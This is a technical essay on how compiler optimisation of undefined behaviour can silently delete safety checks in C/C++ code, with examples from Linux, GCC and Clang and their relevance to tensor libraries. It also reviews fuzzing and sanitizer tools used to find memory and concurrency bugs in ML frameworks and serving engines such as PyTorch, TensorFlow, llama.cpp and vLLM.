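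The label "unsafe deserialisation" also groups memory errors with other flaws. The study's example for this category is the vLLM flaw with sparse tensors, which was caused by a missing bounds check in native code. GitHub also filed PyTorch's restricted-loader flaw under deserialisation and code injection, although its advisory describes heap corruption. Some of the 22 cases are therefore memory errors, but counting them would require reading each case. Searching a vulnerability database only for "out-of-bounds write" would miss the PyTorch flaw, so a search for loader problems should include CWE-502.

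## How compilers turn undefined behaviour into missing checks

vLLM lost a check when PyTorch changed a default setting. A program can also lose a check that is plainly there in its source code, because the compiler leaves it out of the machine code. Compilers assume that a program never does anything undefined, and some checks can fail only after something undefined has already happened. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, call code that a compiler may discard for this reason *unstable code*. A reviewer who reads the source sees the check, and a developer who tests a build made without optimisation will usually see it work.

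### From an assumption to a deletion

Compilers remove any code, including safety checks, that makes no difference to the program's behaviour in runs without an undefined step. Regehr explains in *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior* that the machine code has to behave like the source code only in those runs. If a run does contain an undefined step, the compiler has no obligations for any part of it, including what came before the step. Regehr gives the extreme example of a program with an undefined expression on its first line. Every run would be undefined, so a compiler could report success and produce no machine code.

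Wang and colleagues state the rule for a legal change. A compiler may replace a program with another version if, for every input, either both versions give the same result without undefined behaviour, or the original has undefined behaviour on that input. Suppose a function reads through a pointer `p` and afterwards tests whether `p` is null:

1. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler assumes that `p` is not null at the read.
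2. Nothing changes `p` between the read and the test, so `p` is not null at the test either.
3. The test is therefore always false, and the compiler removes it together with the code it guards.

For a valid pointer, the removal changes nothing. For a null pointer, the original program was already undefined, so the rule allows any result.

A later version of the paper, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2015), in *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, puts the assumption into a formula. Let R(x) mean that the program reaches a particular operation on input x, and U(x) that the operation is undefined on that input. The compiler assumes, for every operation in the program,

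R(x) → ¬U(x)

or in words, "if the program gets here, this operation is defined". It can then delete any statement that no input could reach without breaking one of these assumptions. In the example, the program reaches the guarded code only if `p` is null, but the earlier read requires that `p` is not null. No value of `p` satisfies both conditions.

Most of the code that compilers remove by this reasoning is useless. For example, compilers often copy a small function into its caller, and the function may begin with a null check that the caller has already made unnecessary.

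### The loop-index example

Undefined behaviour also helps compilers to speed up loops, which make up much of the code in a kernel. Popescu and Lopes (2025), in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, give this example:

```cpp
for (int i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
    a[i] = 42;
```

On a 64-bit machine, addresses have 64 bits but an `int` usually has 32, so a literal translation has to widen `i` to 64 bits on every pass through the loop. Making `i` a 64-bit number from the start speeds up this loop by as much as 40% on some processors.

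The two versions differ for one value of `n`. If `n` is 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, `i <= n` is true for every value a 32-bit `i` can hold. If `i` wrapped around, it would go from 2,147,483,647 to −2,147,483,648, and the loop would continue, writing far in front of the array. A 64-bit `i` goes to 2,147,483,648, and the loop ends. Because signed overflow is undefined, the compiler can ignore this case and use the faster 64-bit version, which is also the more sensible one here.

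GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* describes a loop that doubles a signed integer until it overflows and stops being positive. A compiler may remove the comparison because, in ordinary arithmetic, a positive number stays positive when doubled. The loop then never ends. According to the same page, hardly any code depends on wraparound in its loops, so these optimisations are almost always useful in practice.

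The C standard originally left overflow undefined because early processors represented negative numbers in different ways. Some differences between processors remain. Wang and colleagues give the example of shifting a 32-bit 1 left by 32 places, which produces 0 on ARM and 1 on x86. If the standard had required one of these results, compilers would have had to add instructions on the other processor.

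### A test for signed overflow

Suppose a program adds two sizes from a request, both signed 32-bit integers, and the programmer wants to reject a sum that is too large:

```cpp
if (a + b < a) return error;
```

Adding a positive number should make `a` larger, so a smaller result means the sum wrapped around. Take a = 2,147,483,600 and b = 100. The true sum is 2,147,483,700, which is 53 above the maximum for a signed 32-bit integer. On a processor that wraps around, the result is 2,147,483,700 − 4,294,967,296 = −2,147,483,596. That is less than `a`, so the test catches the overflow.

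If overflow never happens, however, `a` can be subtracted from both sides, as in school algebra. The compiler is then left with

```cpp
if (b < 0) return error;
```

Since 100 is not below zero, the program accepts the request. It still calculates the sum, which wraps around on most processors, so the next line may use −2,147,483,596 as a size. When `b` is a constant, as in `a + 100 < a`, the compiler works out the answer in advance and removes the whole line.

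A test that works calculates nothing that could overflow:

```cpp
if (b > 0 && a > INT_MAX - b) return error;
```

`INT_MAX` is 2,147,483,647, so the limit here is 2,147,483,547 and the program rejects `a`.

Wang and colleagues found the faulty pattern in the Linux kernel's code for reserving disk space, which receives an offset and a length from ordinary programs. The code rejected negative values of either, then tested whether `offset + len` was below zero, and a comment shows that this test was meant to catch wraparound. Because the earlier checks had ruled out negative inputs, the C compiler GCC inferred that the sum couldn't be negative and removed the test.

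The same mistake could easily occur in tensor code. A programmer might confirm that `rows` and `cols` are positive, multiply them, and reject a negative product. A compiler could delete that test for the same reason. Even if the compiler kept it, the test would miss some overflows, because in 32-bit arithmetic 65,536 × 65,537 wraps around to the positive number 65,536.

Programmers were detecting integer overflow by testing whether a sum had become negative even before C was standardised. Version 6 Unix, from the 1970s, used the test `mpid + 1 < 0` to detect when process numbers had run out.

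### The pointer test and the dispute of 2008

Programmers have written a similar test for pointers. Here `buf` is the start of a buffer, `buf_end` its end, and `len` an unsigned length from outside:

```cpp
if (buf + len >= buf_end) return error;
if (buf + len < buf) return error;
```

Suppose a 100-byte buffer starts at address 3,000,000,000 on a 32-bit machine, and an attacker sends a length of 1,500,000,000. The sum wraps around to 205,032,704, which is below `buf_end`, so the first line accepts it. The programmer added the second line to catch this case. But C defines pointer addition only if the result stays within the same object or just past its end. Under that rule, adding a length can never produce a smaller pointer, so the compiler can remove the second line. Wang and colleagues found checks like this in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter.

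In 2006, in what may be the earliest such report, a programmer told GCC's developers that the compiler had removed a check on network packets. The developers marked the report as a duplicate and did nothing more. Two years later GCC removed a check from a string-formatting function in plan9port, a set of programs for Unix, causing a crash. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, issued an alert about GCC. Corbet (2008), in *GCC and pointer overflows*, quotes its original advice to avoid GCC 4.2 and later if a large program could not be searched for such checks.

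GCC's developers were annoyed because they had found five other compilers that also removed the check, including LLVM and Microsoft's Visual C++ 2005. One of them exaggerated in a blog post, *GCC vs. CERT* (2008), by saying that every popular optimising compiler does this. Intel and Sun both report in the final version of the alert, CERT Coordination Center's *C compilers may silently discard some wraparound checks* (2008), that they tried the example and could not get their compilers to remove the check. The alert's title now refers to C compilers in general, and CERT concedes in the text that the behaviour is not strictly a vulnerability in the compilers.

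GCC also changed slightly, with later releases making the optimisation by default only at `-O2` and above. (Levels run from `-O0`, which should mean no optimisation, to `-O3`.) Since most projects build their releases at `-O2`, the change mainly helped people who were testing. GCC also gained an optional warning for these cases, with the caution that it would produce many false alarms. The manual text proposed with the warning, in the GCC mailing list's *PATCH RFC*, states that the compiler may assume `p + i > p` is always true.

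The same optimisation can also repair a bug. A programmer writing to the GCC mailing list (2008) described a function that accepts a number `n` if `buf + n < buf + 100`. GCC 4.3.0 reduced this test to `n < 100`. On the programmer's computer, the buffer was just below the 3 GB mark, so with an `n` of 1,500,000,000 the address `buf + n` would have wrapped around and passed the original test. The same `n` fails the reduced test. The programmer asked why CERT wanted people to avoid an optimisation that sometimes removes vulnerabilities.

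According to LLVM's *Clang 20.1.0 Release Notes*, version 20 of the C and C++ compiler Clang reduces `ptr + offset < ptr` to false when the offset is unsigned. Earlier versions of both Clang and GCC reduced it to a test of whether the offset would be negative if read as a signed number.

This could affect a program that loads model files. For example, a loader might use `data + offset < data` to reject the previous section's file, which has a tensor offset of 2⁶⁴ − 64. Read as a signed number, that offset is −64, so a build from an older Clang would reject the file, and a test of the check would pass. Clang 20 removes the check, so upgrading the compiler could reopen the hole without any change to the loader's source code. Comparing the offset with the size of the data section, as the subtraction in the previous section does, avoids the problem because it never forms an invalid pointer.

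### The null check in the Linux kernel

In the case from the Linux kernel, the programmer did not rely on overflow at all. The code belonged to a driver for virtual network devices, and two of its lines were in the wrong order:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;     // reads through tun
if (!tun) return POLLERR;      // too late: GCC removes this
```

On its own, this was a mild defect. The Linux kernel normally keeps address zero inaccessible, so reading through a null `tun` would have stopped the offending process. If an attacker managed to make address zero accessible, the read would have succeeded, but the null check on the next line would have returned an error. GCC deleted that check because it assumed that a pointer the code had already read through could not be null. The function therefore continued with data that the attacker could control.

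CIRCL's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009) lists Linux 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 as affected by a flaw that could let local users gain privileges. The flaw existed only in builds made without `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, a GCC option that stops the compiler from removing null pointer checks. The Register (2009) reported that the code "correctly checks" for a null pointer and that the compiler removes the check. The check was actually one line too late, but the compiled program was still much more dangerous than the source suggested.

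A machine learning kernel could make the same mistake with an empty tensor, whose data pointer may be null. If the kernel reads the first element and only then tests the pointer, the compiler may drop the test. In an ordinary program, the read would usually crash first, which limits the harm to denial of service. But if nothing uses the value, the compiler may drop the read too, and the kernel continues with a null pointer and no check. If it then adds a large index from the request, the resulting address may be valid.

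Compilers can also remove code other than checks. Wang and colleagues describe a FreeBSD function that computed a starting value for random numbers from the time, the process number and a variable that the programmer had deliberately left uninitialised, hoping it would hold a random value. Reading an uninitialised variable is undefined, so Clang discarded the entire calculation, and the starting value no longer depended on the time or the process number.

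### How twelve compilers treated six checks

Wang and colleagues tested how common these deletions were by giving six small checks to 12 C and C++ compilers, two of them open source and ten commercial. For each check they recorded the lowest optimisation level at which the compiler removed it. Taking only the newest version of each compiler in the 2013 paper, the results come to this:

| Check | What the programmer wants to catch | Compilers that remove it | Lowest level |
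|---|---|---|---|
| `x + 100 < x` | signed overflow | 8 of 12 | `-O0` |
| `p + 100 < p` | pointer overflow | 6 | `-O0` |
| `if (!p)` after reading through `p` | null pointer | 4 | `-O1` |
| `abs(x) < 0` | the most negative integer, which has no positive counterpart | 4 | `-O2` |
| `x + 100 < 0`, with `x` known to be positive | signed overflow | 3 | `-O2` |
| `!(1 << x)` | a shift that is too large | 1 | `-O1` |

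Every compiler removed at least one check, and nine of them did so at `-O2` or below. GCC 4.8.1 removed five of the six checks. Only Clang removed the shift check, which a Linux developer had written for a file system. Intel's and Sun's compilers kept the pointer check, which matches what the two companies had told CERT.

Turning optimisation down, which the developers of the Postgres database tried, is an unreliable defence because two compilers, from Texas Instruments and Wind River, removed a signed overflow test even at `-O0`.

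The researchers also tested older versions of GCC and Clang, and concluded that compilers were discarding more unstable code over time. GCC 2.95.3, from 2001, removed one of the six checks, while the 2013 version removed five. The trend wasn't steady. GCC 3.4.6 removed the null check, 4.2.1 kept it, and 4.8.1 removed it again, so a programmer who tested one version could easily have been wrong about the next.

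These results are more than a decade old, and six short examples cannot show how often real programs lose a check. More recent evidence covers single compilers. Popescu and Lopes identified 18 ways in which LLVM 16, released in 2023, exploits undefined behaviour. They found that this had a minimal effect on the speed of whole programs, but they did not repeat the test on safety checks.

Clang's release notes suggest that the trend has continued. Version 10 began to optimise code using the rule against adding an offset to a null pointer, according to LLVM's *Clang 10.0.0 Release Notes*. Version 20 strengthened the pointer optimisation. According to LLVM's *Clang Release Notes*, version 23 removes more writes to objects whose lifetime has ended, but its option for building Windows kernel code now keeps null checks by default.

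### Whose fault it is

The argument was already heated in January 2007, when a programmer using the name felix-gcc reported that GCC had removed an overflow check. The report, *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away* (felix-gcc, 2007), says that the check was there to prevent attacks and that the programmer noticed the problem when it stopped working. GCC's developers closed the report as invalid, and it still has that status.

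GCC's developers mainly argued that a program was wrong if its checks depended on signed overflow. C leaves signed overflow undefined, GCC had relied on this since at least 1994, and a programmer can test for overflow before it happens. They also thought it unfair to slow down the code of people who had written their checks properly. Haley (2008), in *US-CERT Vulnerability Note VU#162289*, later stated the principle in its strongest form, writing that a program with undefined behaviour is "by definition" erroneous and literally has no meaning. CERT's Robert Seacord disagreed that undefined behaviour always makes a program erroneous.

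felix-gcc had some good replies. The test `a + 100 < a` looked the same for every type, so an auditor could recognise it at a glance. The approved version needs the type's maximum value, and a type that an application defines for itself may not have a named maximum. Somebody would also have to find and correct the old checks in millions of lines of existing code. As for speed, felix-gcc timed an arithmetic library with overflow defined as wrapping, and adding two large numbers took 82 processor cycles instead of 84. The developers answered that the gains were mostly in loops, especially loops with bounds checks.

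Defining overflow would not by itself make programs safe. One participant in the GCC mailing list's *Signed int overflow behaviour in the security context* (2007) argued that it would only change which checks programmers had to write. A size that wraps around to 65,536 is too small for its data whether or not the standard defines the wrapping.

The compiler writers are right that the language allows them to remove the test, and CERT's first advice was poor, because a programmer who stopped using GCC could easily have chosen another compiler that did the same. But their position leaves the consequences to people who never see the source code. Attackers target the compiled program, and the owner of a service is no safer because the deletion was legal. The programmers' best complaint is that the compiler removes the test silently. CERT points out that the standard does not require a warning,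 so an auditor who reads the code has no easy way to know that the test is gone. Florian Weimer, a GCC contributor whom Corbet quotes, said frankly that people who choose GCC "want performance, not security".

### Options that assume finite arithmetic

Compilers normally cannot delete floating-point comparisons in this way, because NaN and infinity are ordinary values with defined behaviour. These values and negative zero also prevent some simplifications, which kristerw (2021) lists in *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math*. For example, a compiler cannot simplify `x + 0.0` to `x`, because adding 0.0 to −0.0 gives 0.0.

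Compilers offer options that relax the rules of floating-point arithmetic. GCC's `-ffinite-math-only` allows optimisations which assume that "arguments and results are not NaNs or +-Infs", according to the manual, quoted by pinskia (2006) in a bug report. The better-known `-ffast-math` turns on this option and several others. According to Taylor (2010), in *trouble with -ffinite-math-only*, `-ffinite-math-only` mainly affects comparisons.

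The usual check for NaN is the comparison `x != x`, which is true only for NaN. A compiler that assumes there are no NaNs can replace this comparison with false. In GCC 10.2 with `-ffast-math`, the library function `isnan` can also fail to recognise a NaN, and `isinf` can miss an infinity.

The `-ffinite-math-only` flag can also break the range test from the section on operator arguments, `!(y >= 0 && y <= height - 1)`. That test differs from the simpler `y < 0 || y > height - 1` only in rejecting NaN. The flag lets the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, so it may replace the first test with the second, which accepts NaN.

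`-O2` and `-O3` do not turn on these options. The 2006 GCC manual said that no `-O` option should turn on `-ffast-math`, because it can produce incorrect results, but the later level `-Ofast` does, as GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* states. An option's meaning can also change between compiler versions. Clang's `-ffp-model=fast` assumed finite arithmetic until version 20, which moved that assumption to a new setting called `aggressive`. To tell whether a build is affected, its owner has to check both the options and the compiler version.

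Input checks in these builds can also reject good data. *Fast math SPEC 2017 FP failure for povray*, a discussion among LLVM developers, describes a standard benchmark that draws three-dimensional scenes. When it was built with `-Ofast`, it stopped with an error that the viewing angle had to be smaller than 180 degrees. It ran normally after the tester added `-fno-finite-math-only`.

At least one major machine learning project forbids builds that use the compiler option -ffinite-math-only. Since the change *ggml : prevent builds with -ffinite-math-only* (Gerganov, 2024), the source code of ggml, the tensor library inside llama.cpp, has contained a test that stops compilation if the option is on. Gerganov, the project's founder, explained in the accompanying message that the server had been giving different answers to the same input when it handled several requests at once, and that a contributor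 had traced the problem to this option.

The developers suspected a function called SiLU, which many language models apply to intermediate results:

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For x = −1,000, e⁻ˣ is far too large for a floating-point number and becomes infinity. Dividing −1,000 by infinity gives zero, which is very nearly the right answer. The function depends on this infinity, so if the compiler assumes that infinity never occurs, the compiled code may return NaN or some other value instead.

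The ban was still in place in 2026, when the developers wanted faster arithmetic on AMD's GPUs. According to ggml's release notes, they could not use `-ffast-math` because it implies finite arithmetic. ggml uses infinity for *masking*, in which a model gives a score of minus infinity to any token it must ignore. The developers chose a narrower option, `-funsafe-math-optimizations`, which sped up the arithmetic without producing NaNs.

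ggml's trouble was with wrong answers and no security check was involved. But the same build option would also affect any NaN test that guards an index, and a line that stops compilation protects both. It is much more reliable than a sentence in the installation guide, because the person who adds `-Ofast` to a build script may never have read the guide.

### Bad indices in JAX and XLA

Machine learning has its own compilers, which translate whole models into code for GPUs and other accelerators. JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, uses one called XLA. Its designers gave invalid indices a defined result, so they don't cause undefined behaviour.

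By default, when JAX reads from an array with an index that is too large, it *clamps* the index to the nearest valid one. In the table of 1,000 rows, a request for row 1,000 returns row 999. JAX ignores a write to a position that doesn't exist. An index of −1 means the last row, as in ordinary Python. JAX has these rules partly because code on an accelerator can't easily raise a Python exception partway through a calculation.

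Clamping prevents the memory error but hides the mistake. On a GPU, TensorFlow's gather operator returns a row of zeros for a bad index, which looks odd to someone who inspects it. Clamping an index that is too large returns the last row of the table, which looks like any other row. If the table holds word embeddings, the model reads the wrong word. If each row holds one customer's data, the request leaks the last customer's private data, even though every memory access was valid. Dropped writes also raise no error, so an update to a record may never happen.

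JAX has other settings for programmers who want to notice out-of-range indices. Its `take` function returns NaN by default for an index outside a table of floating-point numbers, and the NaN tends to spread through later arithmetic until somebody sees it. The `checkify` tool can add index checks that report an error. In another mode, the programmer promises that all indices are in range, and JAX adds no handling for those that aren't. This works much as it does in C++, and makes sense only for indices that the program has already checked.

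The results that the language defines also depend on the compiler being correct. XLA is a large C++ program, and several of TensorFlow's 2023 advisories concerned it. The request handler is still the sensible place for a service to reject row 1,000, because it can return an error to the client before the compiled model runs.

### Whether machine learning software has lost checks this way

None of the TensorFlow, PyTorch, vLLM or llama.cpp flaws discussed so far is documented as resulting from an optimiser removing a check. The phrase "undefined behaviour" appears often in TensorFlow's advisories, but in `QuantizedMaxPool` the undefined step was creating a reference from a null pointer, and in `crop_and_resize` it was converting a floating-point value to an integer. Both resulted directly from bad input reaching code that could not handle it.

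The closest case in TensorFlow is `RaggedTensorToTensor`, but its checks were missing from the released program because the developers had used `DCHECK`, not because an optimiser had removed them.

The typical check in tensor code compares an index with the number of rows, which involves no undefined behaviour, so the compiler has to keep it. PyTorch's conversion of an index to an unsigned type is also well defined. A compiler may remove a check that performs a potentially undefined operation before testing the result. In machine learning code, such checks are most likely where a program multiplies dimensions, adds an offset to a pointer, or reads the first element of a tensor that might be empty.

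Deleted checks would also be easy to overlook. An outsider who crashes a kernel with a malformed tensor can report the crash without comparing the source code with the machine code, and a developer who rewrites a faulty overflow test may never learn whether the compiler was removing it. The evidence for deleted checks in the Linux kernel and other system software is strong enough that a reviewer of machine learning code should treat any test of this form as absent. But the recorded flaws give much more reason to worry about checks that nobody wrote.

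## Finding the bugs by running the code: fuzzing and sanitizers

Someone reading source code can easily miss that a check is absent, and may trust a check that the compiler has removed. Running the compiled program avoids both problems. If the lookup has no working bounds check, a test with index 1,000 will read memory past the end of the table, even if the source code contains a check.

Testers can't try every index, shape and setting by hand, so they use *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, runs the code on each one and records the failures. An out-of-bounds read often returns garbage without any error, so a fuzzer alone can miss it. Testers therefore usually build the code with a *sanitizer*, a set of checks that the compiler adds to report memory errors or undefined behaviour while the program runs.

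### Why random bytes fail on operators

Popular fuzzers such as libFuzzer and AFL++ measure which branches of the code each input reaches. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, describe the loop:

1. The fuzzer takes an input, which is a string of bytes, from a queue and changes some of the bytes.
2. A short program called a *harness* turns the bytes into arguments and calls the code under test.
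3. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue.
4. If the program crashed or a sanitizer reported an error, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.

This works well for an image decoder, which expects a string of bytes, but an operator expects tensors with compatible shapes and types. For TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution, the image and the filter must each have four dimensions, the element type must be one of six, the numbers of channels must be compatible, and the list of four strides must begin and end with 1. If a fuzzer chose the first and last strides as random 32-bit integers, both would be 1 about once in 18 quintillion attempts. Nearly every input would fail an early check and never reach the arithmetic after it.

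The inputs that expose bugs satisfy almost all of an operator's requirements but violate one that the kernel does not check. Fuzzers for machine learning frameworks differ mainly in how they produce such inputs.

### IvySyn: starting from the kernel

IvySyn, which Christou and colleagues built in 2022, starts from the kernels because C++ code declares the type of every argument, while Python code need not. It works like this:

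1. IvySyn finds the kernels in the framework's source code and puts a wrapper around each one.
2. It runs the framework's own tests. When a Python test calls a kernel with valid arguments, the wrapper takes over.
3. The wrapper builds a pool of awkward values for each type of argument. The pools include very large positive and negative numbers, empty lists, tensors with a zero in their shape, and tensors with up to 15 dimensions. They also include the test's original arguments.
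4. The wrapper calls the kernel with one combination after another and logs the number of each combination before the call, so the log identifies the culprit after a crash.
5. A separate program restarts the test after each crash, and the fuzzing continues.
6. IvySyn translates the crashing arguments into Python, looks up which Python function leads to that kernel, and writes a short program that reproduces the crash.

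Without the last step, developers could object that the outer Python function would have rejected the bad arguments. The generated program shows whether it does, but not whether an attacker could supply those arguments.

Christou and colleagues used IvySyn to test 1,159 kernels in TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11, and 184 of them crashed. IvySyn generated Python programs that reproduced 135 of the crashes. The frameworks' developers fixed 61 vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVE numbers. In a comparison on 308 TensorFlow kernels, knowing the argument types mattered more than measuring coverage. IvySyn typically found 71 crashes in about nine hours. Google's Atheris, which uses coverage, found 35 when it chose the argument types itself. It found 59, in about 85 hours, when the researchers gave it the correct types.

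Tensors with random dimension sizes, including zero, caused the most crashes, 46 of the 135 that were reproducible. Tensors full of extreme values caused 25, and rearranging the valid arguments in the developers' own tests caused another 19.

IvySyn filled each tensor with a single value, so it could not generate a list of valid indices with one bad index among them. It also skipped settings that TensorFlow fixes when it creates an operator, and kernels that share state between calls.

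### Operator fuzzers from 2025 and 2026

Qin and colleagues' FlashFuzz shows that coverage does help once the harness turns every string of bytes into a usable tensor. FlashFuzz supports 12 PyTorch element types and chooses one by dividing the first byte by 12 and taking the remainder. In their example, the first byte is 19, which leaves 7, the number for 32-bit floating-point elements. The next byte is 10, which leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the tensor has two dimensions. Two more numbers, reduced to remainders below 16, give the shape 3 × 4, and the next 48 bytes supply the 12 elements. Changing the first byte from 19 to 20 produces a tensor of 8-bit integers instead of an error.

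Every function needs its own harness, so FlashFuzz uses a language model to write them from the documentation, a template and helper functions. If a harness fails to compile, it goes back to the model with a description of the problem. This process produced harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions. In runs of eight hours per function, FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had fixed eight of the 42 when the paper appeared.

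Fourteen of the 42 bugs were inconsistencies between CPU and GPU, which FlashFuzz finds by running the code on both and comparing the results. For instance, TensorFlow's `BiasAdd` accepted a two-dimensional tensor with a certain layout setting on a CPU but failed an assertion on a GPU. Another bug made PyTorch's `combinations` use too much memory. To list every way to choose 10 items from 11 with repetition allowed, it first built all 11¹⁰ ordered selections, about 26 billion, and then reduced them to the 184,756 distinct combinations.

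The example harness limits every dimension to at most 15, so it is poorly suited to finding size overflows. GPU-Fuzz, by Li and colleagues, looks for them in a few operators. It uses a constraint solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, to choose parameters that obey the operator's documented rules. GPU-Fuzz then excludes one of the values just used and runs the solver again, which pushes it towards unusual combinations. In one of the paper's examples, the parameters give a pooling operator an output size of 40 × 1 × 67,108,607. The total, 2,684,344,280 elements, is too large for a signed 32-bit integer.

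In five four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz found 26 memory errors per run on average. NNSmith, an older fuzzer that generates whole models, found no memory errors but 293 cases of inconsistent results. The 26 must include repeats, because the project reported only seven distinct invalid memory accesses across three frameworks.

Some serious bugs cause neither a crash nor a memory error. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes a fuzzer that compares two ways of running the same model. The fuzzer found that PyTorch's compiler could return wrong numbers when it merged several operations into one. The developers gave this bug top priority, and it was assigned CVE-2025-46148.

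### What each sanitizer detects and misses

The common sanitizers look for different errors, and none covers all the bug classes in tensor code.

| Sanitizer | What it reports | What it commonly misses |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer (ASan) | out-of-bounds accesses, use of freed memory, memory leaks | accesses that land inside another valid block |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) | signed overflow, use of null pointers, shifts that are too large | most heap errors; unsigned overflow and narrowing, unless the tester turns those checks on |
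| MemorySanitizer (MSan) | decisions based on memory that the program never set | out-of-bounds accesses to memory that the program did set |
| NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer | invalid memory accesses in GPU kernels | wrong numbers; accesses inside a shared memory pool |

ASan surrounds each block of memory with a guard area and reports any access to that area. In the table of 1,000 rows, row 1,000 begins in the guard area, so ASan reports the read. Row 1,000,000 begins 256 MB from the start of the table, and if another tensor is there, ASan reports nothing. A fuzzer therefore needs to try values just outside the valid range as well as enormous ones.

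Model file loaders usually calculate sizes with unsigned integers, which wrap around by definition, so UBSan's standard checks don't report the overflow. ASan can report the consequence only if the test then writes past the undersized buffer. GCC's UBSan also doesn't check conversions of NaN to integers by default, so testers have to enable that check explicitly.

ASan finds the most bugs in practice. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) collects verified vulnerabilities in open-source software and is not specific to machine learning. ASan confirmed 53 of its 68 C and C++ vulnerabilities and UBSan confirmed four, though these numbers partly reflect which sanitizers the projects use.

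ASan and UBSan, as normally used on C++ code, do not check GPU kernels. When Christou and colleagues used ASan to analyse their crashes, they had to leave out four that happened in GPU code. NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer does check GPU kernels, but it cannot detect the boundaries between tensors when a framework pools GPU memory. In PyTorch, setting `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING=1` turns pooling off, so compute-sanitizer can detect where each allocation ends.

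### When optimisation hides the failure

A compiler that removes safety checks can also remove the failure a sanitizer should report. In *Don't Look UB*, Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023) generated small faulty programs and compared sanitizer reports with and without optimisation. They found 17 optimisations in Clang 14 and five in GCC 12.1 that could make a report disappear.

One of their programs allocates 64 bytes and clears them in a loop that runs one time too many. ASan misses the extra write at `-O2` because Clang adds ASan's checks after most of its optimisations, and by then the optimiser may have removed the faulty operation. Clang adds UBSan's checks earlier, and the optimiser then changes less of the code. With both sanitizers on, ASan reports the overflow reliably, even though the UBSan check in this program is unrelated to it. It is therefore normally better to use the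 two together. Clang does not allow ASan and MSan in the same build, so MSan needs a separate one.

If the optimiser removes a faulty write, the compiled program is safe from it, but the fault can return if someone changes the compiler, the optimisation level or even a nearby debugging message. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, usually builds at `-O1`, and AFL++ uses `-O3` by default, but a project may release its software at a different level from both.

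Compiler optimisation does seem to hide bugs from fuzzing, but not often. Isemann and colleagues turned optimisation off in 433 projects and fuzzed them for about 10,000 processor hours. The 424 crashing inputs they collected led to only three previously unknown bugs that optimisation had been hiding. One was an out-of-bounds heap read, about two years old, in an image-processing library.

Turning optimisation off for all fuzzing would make it much slower. On a standard set of benchmark programs, ASan added 91% to the running time at `-O2` and 380% without optimisation. The researchers' modified version of Clang, which keeps the failures they had identified, added 95%. Testers who use an ordinary compiler can fuzz an optimised build and then replay the saved inputs on an unoptimised one, since replaying inputs is much quicker than searching for them.

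### What a clean result on model files means

Ordinary fuzzers are better suited to model files than to operators, because a GGUF file is a string of bytes. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports fuzzing a GGUF parser with AFL++ for 24 hours, with ASan and UBSan enabled. More than 12 million runs produced no crashes or sanitizer reports. The researchers also systematically changed dimensions, offsets, allocation sizes and other fields in valid files, and the parser rejected every altered file.

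That is encouraging, given how often llama.cpp's developers have had to repair this code. But no malformed file got past the parser, so the code that then builds the model was not tested on malformed input. The paper warns that a finite campaign covers only some possible files and that undiscovered flaws may remain.

A fuzzing run that finds no bugs means little without a record of how much code the fuzzer reached. *Fuzz introspector* (2025), a December 2025 coverage report on llama.cpp, lists 6,158 call sites (places where one function calls another) for model loading. Fuzzing had reached 94 of them. One obstacle cut off 6,035 others, including the call to `gguf_init_from_file`, which reads a GGUF file. A fuzzer that can't get past such an obstacle could run for months and find nothing. Another harness may reach the same function by a different route, so anyone judging a campaign should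 look at the combined coverage of all its harnesses.

In llama.cpp, chat templates and grammars are worth fuzzing as well as model files. Chat templates arrange a conversation into a prompt, and grammars restrict what the model can output. *Fuzz introspector* (2026) lists harnesses for both.

A file fuzzer also can't find flaws that depend on timing. By reading the code, Tokarev and Itach found the llama.cpp server flaws that occur while the server unloads an idle model.

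### GRIEF: fuzzing many requests at once

Timing matters in a serving engine because the engine processes several requests in one batch with a shared KV cache, and may reuse one request's cached results for another that begins with the same text. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) introduced GRIEF, which therefore fuzzes whole sets of requests.

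Each input is a timed list of events, such as sending a request, cancelling it, disconnecting or waiting. GRIEF changes the timing of events, adds or deletes them, and joins parts of two lists. It monitors response times, outputs and memory use, and keeps the lists that put unusual pressure on the server. Some requests contain the same prompt, so GRIEF can check whether the answer changes when other requests run at the same time.

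The researchers ran eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and on SGLang, another serving engine. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, ten of them confirmed by developers and two with CVE numbers. However, their table lists only 13:

| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or poor isolation between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Extreme slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

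All ten confirmed findings are in the table, so the missing two are presumably unconfirmed.

A single attacking client could cause one slowdown in vLLM by repeating one kind of request, with never more than one in progress. Eight other clients were using the server normally. Before the attack, they waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, and 3,618 of their requests finished. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds.

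Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold increase. The ratio of the two medians is about 1,550, so the published figure must come from some other measure. Both numbers understate the damage because most requests got no answer. The server reported no errors, and response times returned to normal when the attack stopped.

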